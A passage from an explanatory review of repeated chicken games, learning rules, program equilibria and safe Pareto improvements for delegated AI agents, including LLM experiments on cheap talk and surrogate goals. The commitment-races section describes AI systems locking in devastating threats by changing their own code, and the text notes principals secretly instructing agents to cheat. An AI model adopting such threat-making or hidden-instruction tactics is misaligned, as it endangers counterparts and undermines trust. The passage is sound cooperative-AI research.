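The discount factor can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. At 1/4, the game lasts only 1.33 rounds on average, so very little repetition is enough. The proof in *Repeated Games* allows any equilibrium of the single round as the punishment. If the players used the mixed equilibrium, a deviator would still get 22.5 per round, and the discount factor would have to be at least 0.57.

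The threat is credible because carrying it out gives the punisher 40 per round, whereas Godfather's punishment also hurts Godfather. The deviator can do no better than yield. But the punisher's gain also makes the arrangement fragile, because after a single accident one player gets nothing for the rest of the game, while the other earns more than before and has no reason to forgive. Each player would even profit from persuading its opponent that the opponent had broken the rule.

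A milder rule, under which a deviator has to yield only in the next round before both players swerve again, avoids most of this. A player that goes straight then gains 10 now and loses 30 in the next round, so the rule works if δ is at least 1/3. A player that deviates by accident loses very little. Either rule also has to cover rounds in which both players go straight, since there is then no single deviator to punish. It could, for example, ignore those rounds.

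### What regret matching finds

Hart and Mas-Colell asked whether simple learners could reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator or a rule, and proposed a method called regret matching.

After each round, the player looks back at every earlier round in which it took the same action. It calculates how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had taken the other action in those rounds while the opponent's moves stayed the same. This difference is the player's regret. If the regret is positive, the player switches actions with a probability proportional to it. Otherwise, it repeats its last action.

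Suppose A has swerved in 80 of the first 100 rounds, including the last one, and B swerved in 70 of those 80 and went straight in the other 10. By going straight instead, A would have gained 10 in each of the 70 rounds and lost 30 in each of the 10. Its regret is (700 − 300)/100 = 4. If the switching probability is a hundredth of the regret, A goes straight next with probability 4%. If B had gone straight in 20 of the 80 rounds, A's regret would be zero.

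That is the same three-to-one ratio as in the mediator's advice. The players have no regrets exactly when the record of their play meets the conditions for a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses regret matching, the record converges with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria. The history that all players can see replaces the mediator's signal. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a version for players who see only their own payoffs.

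In chicken, this guarantee means that regret matchers crash at most one time in seven in the long run, because no correlated equilibrium has a higher crash rate. LOLA has no comparable guarantee.

But the set is large. It contains the arrangement that gives both players 26, one in which they crash one time in seven and average only 12.9, and both pure equilibria, in which one player gets everything. Convergence to the set doesn't determine which of these the players will get, and the record may keep moving around instead of approaching a single point.

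Regret matchers can't settle on the mediator's arrangement either. If the record of play enters the set of correlated equilibria and stays there, neither player has any regret, so both repeat their last moves forever. This can last only if those moves form a pure equilibrium, in which one player always yields. Otherwise, the record keeps leaving the set. *Learning When to Take Advice* (2012) aims for convergence to a single correlated equilibrium, but it reintroduces a mediator who sends private advice.

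### Learning to use a signal that means nothing

Agents can also learn how to use a shared signal that has no built-in meaning. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014) studied agents that share radio channels and must avoid transmitting on the same one. All the agents see the same signal, which takes one of K values, and they learn separately for each value who transmits on which channel. The paper proves that they reach an efficient arrangement for every value in a reasonable time, and that the overall result becomes fairer as K grows.

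In chicken, suppose the K values are equally common and a separate coin toss decides who learns to yield at each one. With one value, one player averages 40 and the other 0. With ten values, the expected gap between their averages is about 10 points, and with a hundred it is about 3. The agents are in effect taking turns at random, so each still expects only 20. The paper also assumes that the agents are willing to cooperate, whereas a Bully would go straight at every value.

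*Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) presents a learning rule that makes better use of a common random signal. Its agents spend most of their time at an efficient coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by ignoring the signal altogether. In Hutter's game, the best symmetric equilibrium of this kind is again the one with an average of 26. But the coarse condition doesn't stop a player from gaining by going straight only in the rounds when both are due to swerve, and because the signal is now public, a player can work out which rounds those are.

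### Agents that alternate in step

Two agents that both alternate don't necessarily take turns. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) paired small open language models with copies of themselves for ten rounds of several games, including Snowdrift, whose two-player form is chicken. Each player got 3 if both swerved and 0 if they crashed. If only one went straight, that player got 5 and the other got 1, so taking turns gave each player an average of 3, the same as both swerving. In half the games, each player sent the other a one-sentence message before every round.

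Without messages, both copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed their action after every round in 583 of 600 pairs. In 514 of those pairs, the two copies changed in step, swerving together in one round and crashing together in the next. These pairs averaged 1.5 per round instead of 3. The other 69 pairs took turns. IBM's Granite 3.3 behaved similarly, with 419 pairs in step and 107 taking turns.

This was probably not a failed attempt at turn-taking, because the same models also alternated in a game where one action was always better. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last answer. Whatever the cause, identical players in identical positions have no cue to whose turn it is.

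Although messages were not binding, they cut the share of rounds that ended in a crash from 25.15% to 6.40% across all four models, and raised mutual swerving from 48% to 75%. Rounds in which only one player went straight also became rarer, so the models were agreeing to swerve, not to take turns. The effect varied, and messages made Falcon 3's moves less steady when the prompt presented the game as a social situation. Since the models only played copies of themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether messages would help against an agent built to hold firm.

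### A mediator who chooses the leader

A mediator can also decide who leads and leave the moves to the players. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) tests this with Q-learners in a version of chicken that has a third action, braking. In each of four rounds, one agent leads and the other gives its best reply. If the leader goes straight, it gets 7 and the follower gets 2. If the leader brakes, the follower also brakes and each gets 6.

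With a fixed leader who always goes straight, the follower gets 8 over the four rounds. Two selfish agents who take turns leading get 18 each, and two agents who always brake get 24 each. Agents who take turns could promise to brake when leading if the other later does the same, but neither has a reason to keep that promise in the last round, which weakens it in earlier rounds too. In the experiments, alternation made outcomes fairer but did not achieve the best outcome. When the agents voted on who should lead, they often failed to agree.

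Dodwadmath and Maghsudi then trained a mediator to maximise the payoff of the worse-off agent. It could compare the agents' payoffs so far and reward a fair leader by choosing it again. For the last round, it could also threaten to transfer payoff from one agent to another. With this mediator, the agents reached the fair outcome in chicken with two players and with four. However, the agents had to accept the mediator, and the setup ruled out crashes because followers always gave their best reply.

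### People in repeated chicken

Engle-Warnick (2007), in *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, had 44 people play repeated chicken for money. Each played 20 games against randomly chosen, anonymous partners. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. The payoffs were in Canadian cents:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
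| **Swerves** | 90 | 60 |
| **Goes straight** | 180 | 30 |

In this game, players would have earned the most by taking turns, at 120 each per round on average. They earn 90 each if both swerve, and the threat of having to yield forever can sustain this if the discount factor is at least 0.75. The experiment used 0.8. Participants averaged 82.64, which is more than the 67.5 that players earn in the mixed equilibrium, where they don't coordinate, but less than they would have earned if both had always swerved.

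Players also went straight more often as they gained experience. In all four sessions, they were more likely to go straight if their partner had just done so, which could be retaliation or turn-taking. Turn-takers should also be less likely to go straight if they have just done so themselves, but Engle-Warnick found this in only one session. In the combined data, players were slightly more likely to go straight again. There was no consistent sign of permanent punishment either.

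People seem to take turns more readily in games like the concert game, according to several experiments cited in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did well in the concert game with partners who always chose the same option, but badly with partners who often chose the option with the lower payoff for GPT-4.

### Ownership as a signal

The biologist John Maynard Smith gave the name "bourgeois" to the convention that the owner of a territory fights and the intruder retreats.

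Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its contests, and the payoffs are Hutter's. If all the animals follow the convention, each averages 20. An animal that always fights gets 40 as owner but −30 as intruder, an average of 5. An animal that always retreats gets 30 as owner, because the intruder retreats too, and 0 as intruder, an average of 15. Neither can spread in a population that respects ownership.

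The reverse convention passes the same test with the same numbers. If an animal that follows one convention meets an animal that follows the other, both fight in half of their contests and both retreat in the other half, so their average payoff is 0. Ownership therefore works as a signal only if all the animals follow the same convention.

### Agreeing on the signal

Choosing a signal or convention is itself an equilibrium selection problem. In Puelma Touzel's simulations of chicken, players in a large population copy whichever norm earns more. If half of the signals are for both players to swerve, the population comes to follow the signals from the vast majority of starting points. If only a fifth are, many starting points lead instead to everyone doing the opposite of what is signalled.

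The objection is correct, but it matters much less for conventions that treat both players alike. Two players choosing between the ownership convention and its reverse get 20 each if they match on either one and 0 if they don't, so they have a coordination problem without the conflict that makes chicken difficult. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) lists three ways to solve such problems: the agents can communicate, they can learn from repeated play, or a designer can impose a convention, such as driving on the right.

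The conflict returns if a principal can propose a signal that favours its own side. Suppose a mediator has both players swerve 30% of the time, A go straight alone 60% of the time and B go straight alone 10% of the time. This is also a correlated equilibrium, and it gives A 33 and B 13. B's principal can propose the mirror image. If the agents follow different mediators who draw independently, the payoffs are:

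| | B follows B's mediator | B follows A's mediator |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows A's mediator** | 3.6, 3.6 | 33, 13 |
| **A follows B's mediator** | 13, 33 | 27.6, 27.6 |

The choice of mediator is again a game of chicken, where insisting on one's own mediator corresponds to going straight. The worst outcome is less severe than a crash in every round, but in the mixed equilibrium each principal's expected payoff is only 22.3, slightly less than the 22.5 from playing the original game without a mediator.

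A fair mediator does not remove the original equilibria, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. A principal can therefore still submit a Bully that ignores the advice. Against an opponent that keeps following the 60% arrangement, Bully averages 26, the same as if it also followed the advice. The opponent averages −6, so it does better by ignoring the advice and always yielding, which gives Bully 40.

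## Conditional commitments and safe Pareto improvements

Because a visible commitment not to yield wins at chicken, every principal wants to commit first. But principals can make commitments that depend on each other, and some of these make a crash harmless without deciding who yields.

### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that agents that choose purely by expected consequences are both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and themselves give in to credible threats. An agent that commits before learning what the other has done can therefore control the other's behaviour.

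Which agent counts as committing first depends on what each agent knows, not on when it acts. An agent that works out on Monday what its opponent will commit to on Tuesday, and adapts to it, has lost the race. Thinking about the opponent is therefore risky, and Kokotajlo argues that agents will commit sooner than is good for them as a group, perhaps before they understand which commitments are sensible. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying heavily but use different formulas for what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, neither can back down.

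One objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or carry them out. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code, that others would find such a commitment easier to believe, and that reputation may restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. He is not certain that the problem is big, and he supports his case only with arguments.

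### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each principal submits a program that reads the other's code before it chooses an action. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative program for chicken swerves if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise goes straight. Two copies of this program both swerve and get 30 each. A principal who submits anything else against it faces an opponent that goes straight, and gets at most 0.

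If the code of two such programs differs by a single space, neither will identify the other as a copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, both then defect and get 10 each, but in chicken they crash. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removed the need for identical code in that game. Its programs look for mathematical proofs about what the opponent will do, and never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

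*Modal Chicken*, an informal online post, applies this method to chicken. SwerveBot always swerves and NerveBot never does. CarefulBot in effect goes straight only if it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Two copies of CarefulBot both swerve. If one could prove that the other would swerve, it would go straight, but the other is identical and would go straight too, contradicting the proof. AstuteBot goes straight if it can prove that its opponent would foresee this and swerve.

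The post's author is unsure of the proofs. If they are right, the programs get these payoffs in Hutter's game:

| Payoff to | Against SwerveBot | Against NerveBot | Against CarefulBot | Against AstuteBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SwerveBot** | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **NerveBot** | 40 | −30 | 40 | 40 |
| **CarefulBot** | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **AstuteBot** | 40 | 0 | 40 | 30 |

AstuteBot never does worse than SwerveBot or CarefulBot, so a principal only has to choose between AstuteBot and NerveBot. That choice has the same payoffs as the original game, as does the choice between S++ and Bully. AstuteBot yields to NerveBot because it can read NerveBot's code, so being easy to read helps the more stubborn program. A program that went straight against NerveBot would deter principals from submitting NerveBot, but it would share Godfather's weakness against a Bully.

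DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe how two programs can fail to agree on a meeting time. Each principal expects the other's program to insist on its favourite slot unless its opponent never gives way. The best reply is a program that never gives way, so both principals submit one and the meeting doesn't happen. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive, but it also lets agents verify cooperative ones.

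### Replacing the crash with something harmless

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a cooperative commitment that changes only what happens if neither agent yields. The agents still determine who yields.

In one example of a game of chicken, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to send an army to demand it. If both demand it, the countries go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

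The countries could also send their leaders without armies. No representative would choose this by default, because the other country could then invade. But both governments can tell their representatives to send only leaders, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. The representatives then face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, only the two leaders now meet in the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

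Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement because each player does at least as well as in the original game, whichever outcome the representatives would have reached there.

The same idea works with Hutter's payoffs. Suppose the cars have brakes that can stop them just before impact. Neither car gets through, and each principal gets 0. The principals could then proceed as follows:

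1. Each principal picks the agent it would have sent anyway.
2. They agree that if both agents choose to go straight, both cars will brake.
3. Each tells its agent to choose as if braking were a crash worth −30.
4. Each makes this instruction conditional on the other principal giving the same one.

The agents therefore bargain over the original payoffs, while the principals receive the payoffs in the last column:

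| What the agents do | Principals' payoffs with a real crash | Principals' payoffs with brakes |
|---|---|---|
| A goes straight, B swerves | 40, 0 | 40, 0 |
| A swerves, B goes straight | 0, 40 | 0, 40 |
| Both swerve | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Both play the mixed equilibrium | 22.5, 22.5 | 24.4, 24.4 |
| Both go straight | −30, −30 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, both agents go straight in an average of one game in 16, so the brakes add 30/16, or about 1.9, to each principal's average payoff. The brakes leave neither principal worse off in any row, so the principals can agree to them even if they disagree about which row will occur.

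Other agreements fail because the players disagree about who would win. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if both players expect to win at chicken, neither wants to toss a coin over who yields. Players may also claim to expect a win to get better terms. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) similarly compares chicken with a game that pays each player $5. Under Hutter's payoffs, a guaranteed 25 each is better than the mixed equilibrium, but it is not a safe improvement because a player who would have won the game gets 15 points less.

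Learners that often crash would gain the most. If the two LOLA learners in Lu and colleagues' experiments had trained on the same payoffs, but a crash had given each principal −1, the same as yielding, the principals would have averaged about −0.86 instead of −85.96.

### Why the agents must still fear the crash

Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions about the agents. The first is that agents never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. To show that the assumptions are compatible, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine agents who look up every game in a book. Two games that differ only in these ways are listed on the same page, so the agents get the same advice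 for both.

An agent that acted on its principal's true payoffs would play the game with brakes differently from chicken. Braking and yielding both pay 0, while going straight still gains 10 against an opponent who swerves, so both agents would go straight and each principal would get 0.

The agents could also fear the brakes somewhat, but less than a real crash. If they play the mixed equilibrium for the value they put on braking, the results are:

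| Agents' value for braking | How often each goes straight | Each principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 25% | 24.4 |
| −20 | 33% | 22.2 |
| −10 | 50% | 17.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

When the crash is real, each principal's average payoff is 22.5. If the agents assign braking a payoff above about −21, both principals would therefore have done better without the brakes.

Each principal also has a reason to cheat. If B's principal secretly tells its agent that braking is harmless, that agent can go straight every time. If A's agent still treats a crash as harmful and predicts this, it yields, and B gets 40. Both sides therefore need to verify the instruction, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that it is public and binding. They suggest contracts for human representatives and blockchain programs for software representatives.

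In a program game, each principal can submit a program that follows the instruction if the other program does the same, and otherwise goes straight. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement has a program equilibrium of this kind if each player's default payoff is at least what that player can guarantee itself. Chicken with brakes meets this condition because every outcome gives each player at least 0, and a principal who deviates gets at most 0.

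*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for improvements that need only promises others can verify after the game, such as a promise to disarm. It is easy to check afterwards whether a car braked, but much harder to check whether its agent bargained as if the car would crash.

Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the winner's payoff of 40 in chicken may fall if everyone knows that the cars will brake. In the usual story, part of that payoff is admiration for taking a grave risk, and this admiration may disappear once the risk is gone.

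### Which replacement the principals would accept

The principals could replace the crash with something other than braking. Both cars could swerve, for a payoff of 30 each, or A could pass while B waits, for 40 to A and 0 to B. A prefers the second arrangement, while B prefers the reverse, in which B passes and A waits. If each insists on its own favourite, they reach no agreement and the crash remains, so choosing a replacement is another game of chicken. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a principal can accept whichever safe improvement the other side demands and still be no worse off than by default.

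DiGiovanni and colleagues asked what principals would accept if each maximises its own expected payoff, given possibly mistaken beliefs about the other's program. Their programs combine a default program with a renegotiation routine. The routine computes the outcome the two defaults would produce. If both players could do better than that outcome, as they could if it were a crash, and both routines propose the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they play their defaults.

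The default program can be as inflexible as NerveBot, so a principal in a commitment race can commit to going straight and still renegotiate if the other side has made the same commitment. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding the renegotiation routine never lowers a principal's expected payoff, provided the principal is certain that other programs won't punish its willingness to renegotiate.

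The routines may still propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program's set. In chicken, A loses nothing by accepting any replacement for the crash that gives B exactly 0 and A between 0 and 40. Likewise, B can accept any replacement that gives A exactly 0 and B between 0 and 40. The only outcome in both sets gives each program 0, which is what the brakes provide. Without brakes, the programs could get the same average payoff by tossing a coin to choose between mutual swerving and a crash.

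In general, each player gets at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In chicken, the efficient outcomes range from 40 and 0, through 30 each, to 0 and 40, so each player is guaranteed at least 0. The result again assumes that nobody punishes a program for accepting more outcomes.

The guarantee is no higher because A may still hope to win. If A also accepted replacements that gave B 20, B would have a reason to reject the ones that gave it nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that rational principals can fail to get more than the guaranteed minimum, even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly.

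### Whether a softer crash invites harder bargaining

The instruction makes the agents act as if they could crash, but their principals know the cars will brake. Suppose each principal again chooses between NerveBot and AstuteBot, this time for a car with brakes.

| | B sends AstuteBot | B sends NerveBot |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends AstuteBot** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **A sends NerveBot** | 40, 0 | 0, 0 |

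With the brakes, NerveBot does better against AstuteBot and no worse against itself. If both principals send NerveBot, each gets 0, whereas without the brakes each would expect 22.5 in the mixed equilibrium. The brakes are therefore a safe improvement only if the principals would have sent the same agents without them.

The theorem about adding a renegotiation routine compares programs with the same default, so it doesn't answer this objection. Principals might still choose more aggressive defaults once they know that a crash is harmless. To avoid this, they could choose their agents before agreeing on the brakes, but a principal who expects that agreement can still prepare for it by sending a NerveBot.

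A more generous replacement would reduce the penalty for aggression. If both cars swerved instead of braking, two NerveBots would get 30 each. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a related device, a mediator that players can hand their chosen actions to and that looks for an outcome better for everyone who did so. In a two-player game, a player never does worse by handing over an action than by taking it directly. In chicken, both players could hand over "go straight", and the mediator could have both swerve. But a player who would otherwise have won then gets 30 instead of 40, so this is not a safe improvement on the original game.

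### Keeping the losses real

The principals wouldn't be tempted to send more aggressive agents if a clash actually harmed them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study improvements of this kind, in which the agents choose between tokens that stand for the original actions. The principals commit in advance to what they will do for each pair of tokens. For the agents to keep playing as before, each player's new payoffs must be a rescaled version of its old ones.

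In one of their examples, a version of chicken, each player gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one player goes straight, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player also has an option to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing, so no sensible agent would choose it. But the principals can arrange that when the tokens are "straight" for the first player and "swerve" for the second, the first goes straight, the second concedes, and the first pays the second 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With similar arrangements for the other token pairs, every payoff becomes half its old value plus 2.5, so a crash now gives each player −2 instead of −9.

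This doesn't work with Hutter's payoffs. Mutual swerving already has the highest possible total, so any improvement has to leave it at 30 each. Stretching the scale around 30 would lower the payoff of 0 for yielding, and compressing it would lower the winner's 40.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by adding an outside bettor. In Hutter's game, both cars could always swerve, for 30 each, while a contract with the bettor adjusts the payoffs according to the tokens. If only A's token is "straight", the bettor pays A 10 and collects 30 from B. If both are "straight", the bettor collects 60 from each. After these transfers, the principals' payoffs match Hutter's table, including −30 each for a clash.

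The bettor never loses money on these transfers, so it should be willing to pay for the contract in advance. If the agents play the mixed equilibrium, the bettor collects 15 on average. If it pays that much for the contract and the principals split the payment equally, each principal averages 22.5 + 7.5 = 30, as much as if both agents always swerved. A principal still has the usual reason not to send a NerveBot, because a clash costs real money. The bettor has to trust the players not to agree secretly that both tokens will be "swerve", because it would then collect nothing.

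Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that outside bettors make a safe improvement possible in almost any game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. In their tests on randomly generated games, payments between players also made safe improvements larger and much more common than earlier methods did.

### A test with language models

The brakes work only if an agent responds to a harmless clash as it would to a real one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can respond to harmless threats as they would to real ones. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. The owner can give his agent a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about stopping the company from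 burning that money as about stopping it from spending the money on rumours. The company can then threaten to burn the money instead, and this threat is equally likely to work. If the agent refuses and the company carries out the threat, the restaurant suffers no damage.

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with a real threat and a harmless one that would cost the threatener the same. They sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the harmless threat with how often it had originally given in to the real one.

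The simplest method was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model on examples of the desired responses. A third used three prompts. The first asked whether the scenario contained a harmless threat, the second replaced any such threat with the corresponding real one, and the third asked for a response without mentioning surrogate goals. Oesterheld and colleagues separated these steps because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. The same problem arises with agents that know about the brakes.

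Fine-tuning and the three-step method matched the original behaviour about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for side effects such as the models becoming too eager to stop people from burning money when nobody was making a threat.

The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, now several generations old. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust the prompts before testing the methods. The models responded to written scenarios rather than to an opponent that could choose between a real threat and a harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the agent has it, and an opponent in chicken would need the same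 confidence before agreeing to the brakes.
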